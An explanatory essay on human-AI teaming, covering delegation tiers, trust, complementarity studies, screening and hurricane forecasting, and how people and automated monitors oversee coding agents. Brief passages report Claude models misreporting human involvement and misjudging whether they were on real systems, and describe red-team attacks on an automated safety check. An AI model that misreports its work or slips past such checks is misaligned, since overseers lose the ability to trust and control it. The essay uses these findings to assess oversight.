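In the most familiar model, a person describes what they want, the AI writes a draft and the person corrects it. This suits work where a competent reader can correct a draft faster than they could write one. Cui and Yasseri call an AI in this supporting role an assistant, and one of their examples is Google Translate. A translator can start from its version and fix the mistakes.

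Mistakes in AI drafts may be hard to see, because a translation can read well and still leave out the word "not". Bara argues that these drafts get less scrutiny than they need because they look polished. In his framework, HAIF, he therefore advises teams to set aside 15–30% of the effort for specifying the task and 30–60% for checking the result. These percentages are his own estimates.

Work that a person and an AI develop together over a long conversation is harder to check because there is no single draft to review. Bara suggests that every 25 to 30 minutes the person should stop and state in their own words, without the AI's help, what they have decided and why. Someone who can't do this may be following the AI without realising it.

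An AI can also act as a critic, looking for flaws in a person's initial decision so that the person can reconsider it. Afroogh and colleagues call this the adversarial role, and it suits important decisions that can wait. Cui and Yasseri describe a similar role, the coach. One kind of AI coach watches a team work and makes suggestions when it infers that the members understand the task differently.

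People learn to ignore an AI critic that objects too often. Suppose 5% of a manager's decisions are bad, and the AI objects to 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Only about a third of its objections will be right. But if the manager takes them all seriously, she may abandon a good decision because of a persuasive but mistaken objection.

### When the AI assigns the work

Ride-hailing apps reverse the usual roles, since the software assigns work to people. It collects requests, chooses a driver for each, finds another if the first declines, and follows the trip. This arrangement suits large numbers of small, similar jobs that need to be matched with workers quickly.

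Cui and Yasseri call this role the manager and extend it to hiring and promotion, where they suggest that AI may reduce human bias. But a system trained on biased decisions may repeat that bias. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, cite research suggesting that people may see work assignments as fairer when an algorithm makes them than when a person does.

An AI manager often lacks context. A program that schedules hospital shifts could assign a week of nights to a nurse who is having chemotherapy, because nobody has entered that information. A human manager would probably fix the mistake after a short conversation. When software sets the schedule, the nurse needs to be able to appeal to a person with the power to change it.

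### Promotion and demotion

A team may want to give an AI more freedom as it proves itself. HAIF has four tiers for this.

| Tier | What the AI does | How people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person do the work | As part of doing the work |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the result | Full review before delivery |
| 3. Monitored | Produces the result | Automated checks, plus review of a sample afterwards |
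| 4. Bounded | Works independently within set limits | Handling exceptions, plus periodic audits |

In tier 2, the AI drafts and a person edits. Tier 4 is close to deferral. Teams can also ban AI from a task.

Bara recommends at least three work cycles at tier 1 before promotion to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and another eight before tier 4, with few errors and no critical ones. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without approval. Bara made promotion harder than demotion to counteract the pressure to delegate too early.

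With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, an AI needs at least 32 weeks to reach tier 4. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A team that treated each new model as unproven might never get past tier 2 or 3. If it carried over the old model's record instead, it would be trusting a system it hadn't tested.

HAIF also requires every delegation to be reversible, meaning that the team can easily take the work back without blaming anyone, though this doesn't undo what the AI has already done. Someone must still know how to do the work, so teams schedule periods when people do it without AI. In Bara's fictional example, a developer admits that they haven't written a test from scratch in three months.

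In the same example, the team reviews 15% of the software tests that the AI writes, and a faulty one turns up outside the sample. The team then raises the share to 25%. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the AI makes mistakes but a poor way to catch them, since a 25% sample would still miss any particular faulty test three times out of four.

Every output also needs a named human owner, even at tier 4, where the owner may only confirm that the monitoring worked. Bara's reason is that when a "process" is accountable, nobody has enough incentive to keep checking. The rule is sensible if the owner can slow the work down or send it back. Otherwise the owner is like the benefits officer with 96 seconds per case.

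### How much to trust the AI

HAIF ties an AI's freedom to its record, but people may trust the AI more or less than its record deserves. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for managing this trust. They argue that trust is best when it matches what the system can do, which may be well below the maximum. People who trust a system too much stop monitoring it, while those who trust it too little don't use it even when it would help them.

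CHAI-T divides a team's work into episodes. In one example, an AI monitors data from a radio telescope and alerts a person when it can't identify an odd reading. The person investigates or gives the AI feedback, and the episode ends. How well the episode went affects how much the person trusts the AI in the next one. Explanations and close monitoring may matter most when the person has little experience with the system.

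The framework doesn't specify how much trust a given team needs. McGrath and colleagues leave that to experiments on each kind of team. Choosing what to measure will be difficult, because earlier research has identified more than 470 factors that affect trust in AI.

### Whether AI can be a teammate

McGrath and colleagues write about people and AI as teammates, and so do many other researchers. Others think the word is a mistake.

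Klein and colleagues started from what people do when they work together. Each person agrees, usually without saying so, to pursue the shared goal, clear up misunderstandings and give warning before dropping out. The researchers called this agreement the Basic Compact. They then listed ten things a machine would have to do to be a team player:

- enter into the Basic Compact
- model what the others intend and how they are getting on
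- be predictable
- accept direction
- make its own status and intentions obvious
- interpret the others' signals
- negotiate goals
- plan collaboratively
- help direct attention to what matters
- help keep down the cost of coordinating

In 2004, Klein and colleagues saw no machine, existing or expected soon, that could do everything teamwork requires in the way people do. They imagined that agents might eventually join a team "in the way a young child or a novice can". In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, Stefik (2024) judged that AI still fell short. He also pointed out that Klein and colleagues had described how hard it would be to build human-like collaborators but had not recommended building them.

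Agents have since improved at several items on the list. They can explain a plan, ask what the user meant and change course when told to. Predictability may be harder to achieve because, as Klein and colleagues observed, making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. An agent that changes its behaviour to suit you may leave you unsure what it will do next.

Ben Shneiderman, who argued for direct control in the 1997 debate, objects to the idea of an AI teammate. In an excerpt from his book published in *Hitting the Books*, he argues that human teammates are very different from computers and that the word "teammate" may mislead users about what a machine can do. He prefers "tele-bots", devices that people control. HFES's *Book Review* describes his ideal of "supertools" as powerful automation that enhances what its user can do. In SF Magazine's *Robots aren't fellow travelers*,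 Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan similarly warns that people who treat robots as teammates may grow attached to them, expect them to take responsibility and use them for the wrong things.

Lou and colleagues argue that seeing AI as a fixed tool is the opposite mistake, because people then fail to use its ability to adapt and contribute ideas. But they accept that an AI can't be fully responsible for its decisions and may tell users what they want to hear.

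The two sides are partly answering different questions, because an AI can coordinate like a teammate without being responsible for the result. A sheepdog, for example, reads the shepherd's signals, acts on its own initiative and is far more than a tool, but if it kills a lamb, the shepherd has to pay. Designers can also improve coordination without deciding whether to call the AI a teammate. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that users mainly need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily, and Shneiderman would want the same from a tele-bot.

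### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows which of these arrangements people choose when nobody assigns them one. The company examined sessions in Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program) made through its public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

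| Measure | Lower experience or complexity | Higher experience or complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

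Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that users start by checking each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, and later monitor the agent as it runs and step in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default, so some users may simply take a while to change the setting, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures on how auto-approval and interruptions vary with experience also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results in February, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and people who came to distrust the agent may have stopped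 using it long before reaching that number. That could also explain why these results differ from research cited by McGrath and colleagues, in which trust in AI without a physical body tended to start high and fall.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it, so the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they catch. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already had enough help.

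Anthropic suggests that people are less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Claude partly made up for the reduced supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks in Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

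Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them against the underlying data because of privacy rules. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude models misjudged whether they were acting on real systems, so their judgment of what is irreversible may also be unreliable. Claude also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits. However, a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

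Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result by running it before they use it. A lawyer can't test a contract that way. Anthropic expects the shift from approving to monitoring to be slower in fields where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, because approvals slow down its product, but the evidence of confirmation fatigue supports the advice.

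Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (August 2026) reported on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks.

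### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" here refers to a level on a scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic took from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. That paper rated how far current AI automates more than sixty research tasks. IT之家 explains that the AI leads at level 4, where it can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. At level 5 it works with no human involvement. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5, but more than 90% was at least at the level of collaboration. By this definition, the 26% includes work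 that Claude did alone under supervision and work in which people still took some part.

To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 groups, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The two copies may share a tendency to overrate Claude's role.

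The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4. Progress of the same size within level 3 would not have changed the percentage.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements. An early outside assessment suggests this may be hard. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even with that evidence, METR remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

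### How many agents one person can oversee

When one person directs many agents, she gives each a goal, answers their questions and checks what they produce. This suits work that divides into separate parts, such as fixing 40 unrelated bugs in a program. The number of agents she can handle is her span of control, a management term for the number of people who report to one boss.

Suppose each agent works alone for a time w and then needs the person for a time h. While she deals with one agent, the others keep working, so the most she can oversee without making any of them wait is

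n = 1 + w/h

| Agent works alone for | Person's time per stop | Agents at most |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |

The typical Claude Code turn in Anthropic's autonomy study lasted about 45 seconds, which would leave time for only a second agent. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes in January 2026. Agents can work for longer now, but the table shows that questions that take her less time to answer help as much as longer turns. Cutting her time per stop from 15 minutes to 5 raises the limit from four agents to ten.

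The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the agents stop at convenient intervals. In practice, several may need her at once, especially if they share faulty instructions. She also has to remember what each one was doing, which adds to h. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload among ten problems that could seriously affect the performance of military operators who supervise networks of automated systems. An overloaded supervisor either holds up the agents or starts approving things without reading them.

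The formula also counts only the times when an agent asks for her help. An agent that has misunderstood its goal may never ask, so she would have to spend time checking agents that seem to be doing well.

A firm can stretch her span by having another AI decide what she sees, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's monitor flags 100,000 records in a week, of which 50 reach human reviewers. If each record took 15 minutes to read, the 50 would take 12.5 hours, while all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 625 people. A second monitor checks actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made. No human team could have reviewed all those decisions, so how well people oversee these agents depends mostly on how good the monitors are. Planting known errors would test the monitors, just as it would test the reviewers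 in the benefits office.

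## When a human-AI team does better than either alone

A firm can plant known errors to test whether a human reviewer and an AI monitor do better together than either does alone. Suppose the reviewer alone catches 60% of the planted errors and the monitor alone catches 80%, but together they catch only 75% because the reviewer makes the final decision and dismisses some correct warnings. The firm would catch more errors if it let the monitor decide.

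Complementarity means that a human-AI team does better than its better member working alone. Researchers call it human augmentation when the team does better than the person alone, which is an easier standard to meet. The team above achieves augmentation, since its 75% is higher than the person's 60%, but not complementarity. An experiment can test for complementarity only if it also measures how well the AI does alone, which many don't.

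### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person then sees both answers and makes the final decision.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Only the AI | 16 |
| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 4 |

The AI alone scores 90 and the person alone scores 80. If the person keeps every answer that both agree on, the team's score depends on how the person settles the 22 disagreements. Settling all of them correctly would give a score of 96. Settling half correctly would give 85, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To match the AI, the person has to settle 16 of the 22 correctly, or 73%.

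A human-AI team can beat its better member only if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases and the team can tell who is right when they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) express this mathematically in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, in terms of how often each member corrects the other's errors.

To do better than the AI alone, a person needs some clue about the particular case, such as a smudge on a scan that the AI has mistaken for a tumour. A person who knows only that the AI is more accurate overall should always follow it, and the team will then score 90, the AI's own score.

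When a question has more than two possible answers, a team has another way to do better than either member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member proposed at first. For example, a doctor and an AI that suggest different wrong diagnoses might find the right one by discussing why they disagree.

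Complementarity usually gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose a new model scores 97, the person still scores 80, and the person is right and the AI wrong in only one case. The AI is then right and the person wrong in 18, so the person has to settle 18 of the 19 disagreements correctly, or about 95%, for the team to match the AI's score. Settling all 19 correctly would raise the team's score by only one, to 98.

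### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

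| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

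On average, the teams did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than both people alone and AI alone (complementarity). In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The apparent gain in creation tasks could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes zero and it is based on only 34 of the 370 results. The difference between the two kinds of task is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.006).

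The largest difference depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If the errors of people and AI were independent, people would have correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI for the birds but only about 60% for the reviews, where always siding with the AI would have been correct 69% of the time.

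Results varied widely around the averages, and many individual teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so we can't learn much from these results about other arrangements. It can also be hard to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, so a firm can't simply choose the better one without testing both on its own work.

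According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), most of the AI systems in these experiments were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and the experiments predate frontier language models.

### Whether generative AI changes the pattern

The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for experiments, read the papers and extracted the results. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

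Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot, and removing outliers shrinks the effect to −0.20. So the data don't show that teams have become worse at combining their strengths.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. The agents may also have made mistakes. An AI from a different company checked samples of their work and found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in 30 papers, but people checked only a small amount of it. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to appear, so few of the experiments could have used models from late 2026.

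Some recent human-AI teams have done better than either the people or the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, which itself had advice from a conventional planning algorithm. These teams scored 0.534 on average across three scenarios. The study also tested people with only the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm, and the better of these two scored 0.484. The gain of about 10% is unlikely to be luck, but the test was narrow because all three scenarios came from one kind of task.

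Evidence from medical diagnosis suggests that people and newer models make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and models did best because their errors partly cancelled out.

### Breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is one of the best-tested uses of AI in medicine. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the standard kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and helped them detect suspicious areas.

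| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists who used AI detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research. The small difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance.

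The review also reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but the higher detection rate alone doesn't show how much.

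The trial is good evidence of augmentation, but it can't show complementarity because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Another trial in the review, ScreenTrustCAD, also measured AI alone. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. That order would suggest complementarity, but the margins of error overlap, and these figures leave out how many healthy women each arrangement recalled for further tests.

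AI alone can also do better than a single radiologist at finding cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. (Both figures are lower than in Sweden, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.) But it also wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the radiologist. When the researchers tried the system at 12 sites, they had to adjust its threshold for flagging a scan.

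### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting provides the comparison that the Swedish trial lacks. In the 2026 season, through September 6, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The center's five-day Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% improvement on that would be almost 50 nautical miles.

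People make the official forecasts with help from AI. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center began using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's model to some of the multi-model blends its forecasters consult. For storm paths, this human-AI team did worse than its best member, DeepMind's model. On average, the forecasters made the forecast less accurate when they departed from the model's path.

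This was harder to see before the season. In 2025, DeepMind's model was only slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic forecasts, and only up to three days out, according to the center's own review, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model. Forecasters were reasonable not to simply copy one promising new model, although the case for relying on it is stronger after a second good year.

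The center also deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't start and stop an evacuation each time. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error. But James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the data, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner, a benefit that average error doesn't measure.

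DeepMind's model predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecast. A program called HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases, did better than both. So even when combining several predictions helps, a person may not be the best one to do it.

The apparent success of human-AI teams in the screening trial and their apparent failure in the hurricane season come from different comparisons. The Swedish researchers compared the team with people who had no AI, while the hurricane figures compare the team with the AI alone. Forecasters with AI would probably also beat forecasters without it. The Swedish trial had no group with AI alone, which might have beaten the radiologists or fallen well short of them.

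### Trusting the AI too much or too little

When a human-AI team does worse than its better member, the person may have trusted the AI too much or too little. Automation bias makes people accept wrong advice and make mistakes they would have avoided alone. People may also reject good advice, for example because they dislike taking it from a machine or stick to their first opinion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted the AI when it was right.

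In the example with 100 cases, automation bias can make the team miss some of the 6 cases that only the person gets right, and rejecting good advice can make it miss some of the 16 that only the AI gets right. If the person rejects good advice in 6 or more of those 16 cases, the team can't beat the AI, even if the person never accepts bad advice.

Correcting one mistake can therefore make the other worse. Suppose the person accepts 90% of the AI's good advice and resists half of its bad advice, and the team averages 91.4. After a training course on the dangers of AI, the person resists 80% of the bad advice but accepts only 75% of the good, and the team's average falls to 90.8.

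In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, checking can only improve on the AI's accuracy, but the meta-analysis shows that involving people often reduces it.

Campagner and colleagues found a further difficulty in seven clinical case studies, which they call the "dominance trap". When the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person may stop correcting it, and the team then gets wrong the few cases the person could have corrected. But they also found that a team can do better than either alone despite some automation bias, if the person and the AI make sufficiently different mistakes.

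### A thousand dangerous commands

Permission prompts in Claude Code give people many chances to show automation bias. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people approve a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's automated check. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the check caught 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

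| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A team in which either the testers or the check could block a command would have caught 943 of them, compared with 937 for the check alone. This is complementarity, but the gain is only six commands, and someone would have to read every prompt to achieve it. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, a lower rate than their 13.6% overall, so the same commands are probably hard for both people and the check to recognise. If the testers could also overrule the check, the team would do much worse than the check alone.

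Attention seems to be part of the problem. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The experiment also didn't measure how often the check blocks safe commands, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the unsafe ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more careful testers probably wouldn't have closed it.

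### Remedies with some evidence

People often propose having the AI explain its answers or state how confident it is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither significantly affected team performance. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for complementarity, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. An explanation can help someone spot a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

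Dividing the work looks more promising. If the AI does the parts it is better at and the person does the rest, nobody has to resolve disagreements case by case. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the AI separate parts in advance, and their average gain (g = +0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better when compared with people alone and with their better member. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because such teams may also have differed in other ways. The Swedish trial also divided some of the work, using the AI to select which scans needed a second radiologist.

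To fix the problem with permission prompts, Anthropic took most of the decisions away from people. In August 2026, it made auto mode, which relies on an automated check instead, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with simulated dangerous actions, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The share of attacks the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it had not. These attacks were harder to detect than ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't show how often the check fails in normal use.

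People may also do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they find more errors in them, because some rejections will be matters of taste.

### Rare disasters

Vaccaro and colleagues raise an objection to judging teams by average accuracy. A person who lowers the average may still be worth including if they prevent some rare but very serious errors.

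In the example with 100 cases, suppose one of the 6 cases that only the person gets right is a potential disaster, where an error does 50 units of harm, while every other error does 1. The AI alone makes that error and nine others, for a total harm of 59. If the person settles half of the disagreements correctly, the team gets only 85 cases right, compared with the AI's 90, but it avoids the disaster half the time, so its expected harm falls to 39.5.

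But the disaster could just as well be among the 16 cases that only the AI gets right. The AI alone would then avoid it, and the cost would be only 10, while the team's expected cost would still be 39.5. So the objection supports including a person only if we have reason to think they will get the disastrous cases right.

Hurricane forecasters seem to pass this test. A storm that strengthens rapidly just before it reaches land is especially dangerous because people have little time to prepare. In 2025, official forecasts predicted rapid strengthening better than the models did in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure, which an algorithm that predicts the storm's path does not do.

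The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, which were rare and potentially disastrous, the kind of error that people are supposed to catch. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who knows the system and reads one such change carefully may do much better than a tester reading a fiftieth routine prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

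## Collective intelligence in groups of people and groups of machines

Like a team of one person and one AI, a larger group benefits when its members make different mistakes, whether they are people or machines. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to perform well across many kinds of task, often better than any member could alone. It is called machine collective intelligence when the members are AI systems that pool or coordinate their work.

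People use the term "collective intelligence" for two different things. One is what Cui and Yasseri call the wisdom of crowds, in which people can contribute without meeting, as when the organiser of a village fair averages 500 visitors' guesses of a pumpkin's weight. Cui and Yasseri note that researchers often confuse this with collective intelligence in a narrower sense, in which members interact and adapt to one another, as a lifeboat crew does. Conversation might make the pumpkin guesses worse because visitors would copy one another, but lifeboat crew members need to talk to one another to carry out rescues well.

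### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. In two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on a wide variety of tasks. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, helped explain how well a group did across the tasks.

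A group's collective intelligence factor, c, wasn't strongly correlated with the average intelligence of its members or that of its most intelligent member. It was higher in groups whose members were more socially sensitive and shared speaking turns more equally, and in groups that included more women. These are correlations, so they don't show that enforcing equal speaking time would improve a group's work.

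Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and argued that the evidence for a general factor was still insufficient. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede thinks team performance is too complex for one factor to predict because leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect it. Woolley, Kim and Malone, who defend the factor, answered the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

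*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a much larger analysis, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, called c. How a group worked together predicted its c best, followed by its members' individual skill and the group's composition.

Even if c exists, it may not predict well how a group will do on a new task. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance between groups. The correlation for individual IQ was even lower, at 0.06, but that figure comes from only five samples. The review *High-performing teams* also describes research in which a single factor appeared only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, while tasks involving planning,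 creativity or conflict needed several factors. A firm choosing a team to design a product would therefore learn little from how well the team solves puzzles.

### Memory, attention and reasoning

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 22 studies and found strong support for dividing collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning.

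- Collective memory includes knowing who knows what. Nobody else has to learn how to close the road if they all remember that Priya did it last year.
- Collective attention directs the members' effort to what needs it, so that two people don't both book a band while nobody books the toilets.
- Collective reasoning lets the group settle what it wants and how to get it, such as whether the party should raise money or just be fun.

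Groups of AI agents need the same three things. A shared file can serve as memory, and one agent can direct the others' attention by assigning the work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* describes a 2026 proposal for distributing all three between people and AI.

### What averaging does to errors

The mathematics is simplest for the pumpkin kind of group, whose members don't interact. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an exact formula for the error of an average:

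squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own mean. Suppose three neighbours guess that 40, 50 and 75 people will come to the party, and 60 come. Their mean guess is 55.

| Guess | Squared error (truth: 60) | Squared distance from the mean (55) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 225 |
| 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 75 | 225 | 400 |
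| Average | 241.7 | 216.7 |

The formula gives a squared error of 241.7 − 216.7 = 25. The mean guess is therefore off by 5, while the best individual guess is off by 10.

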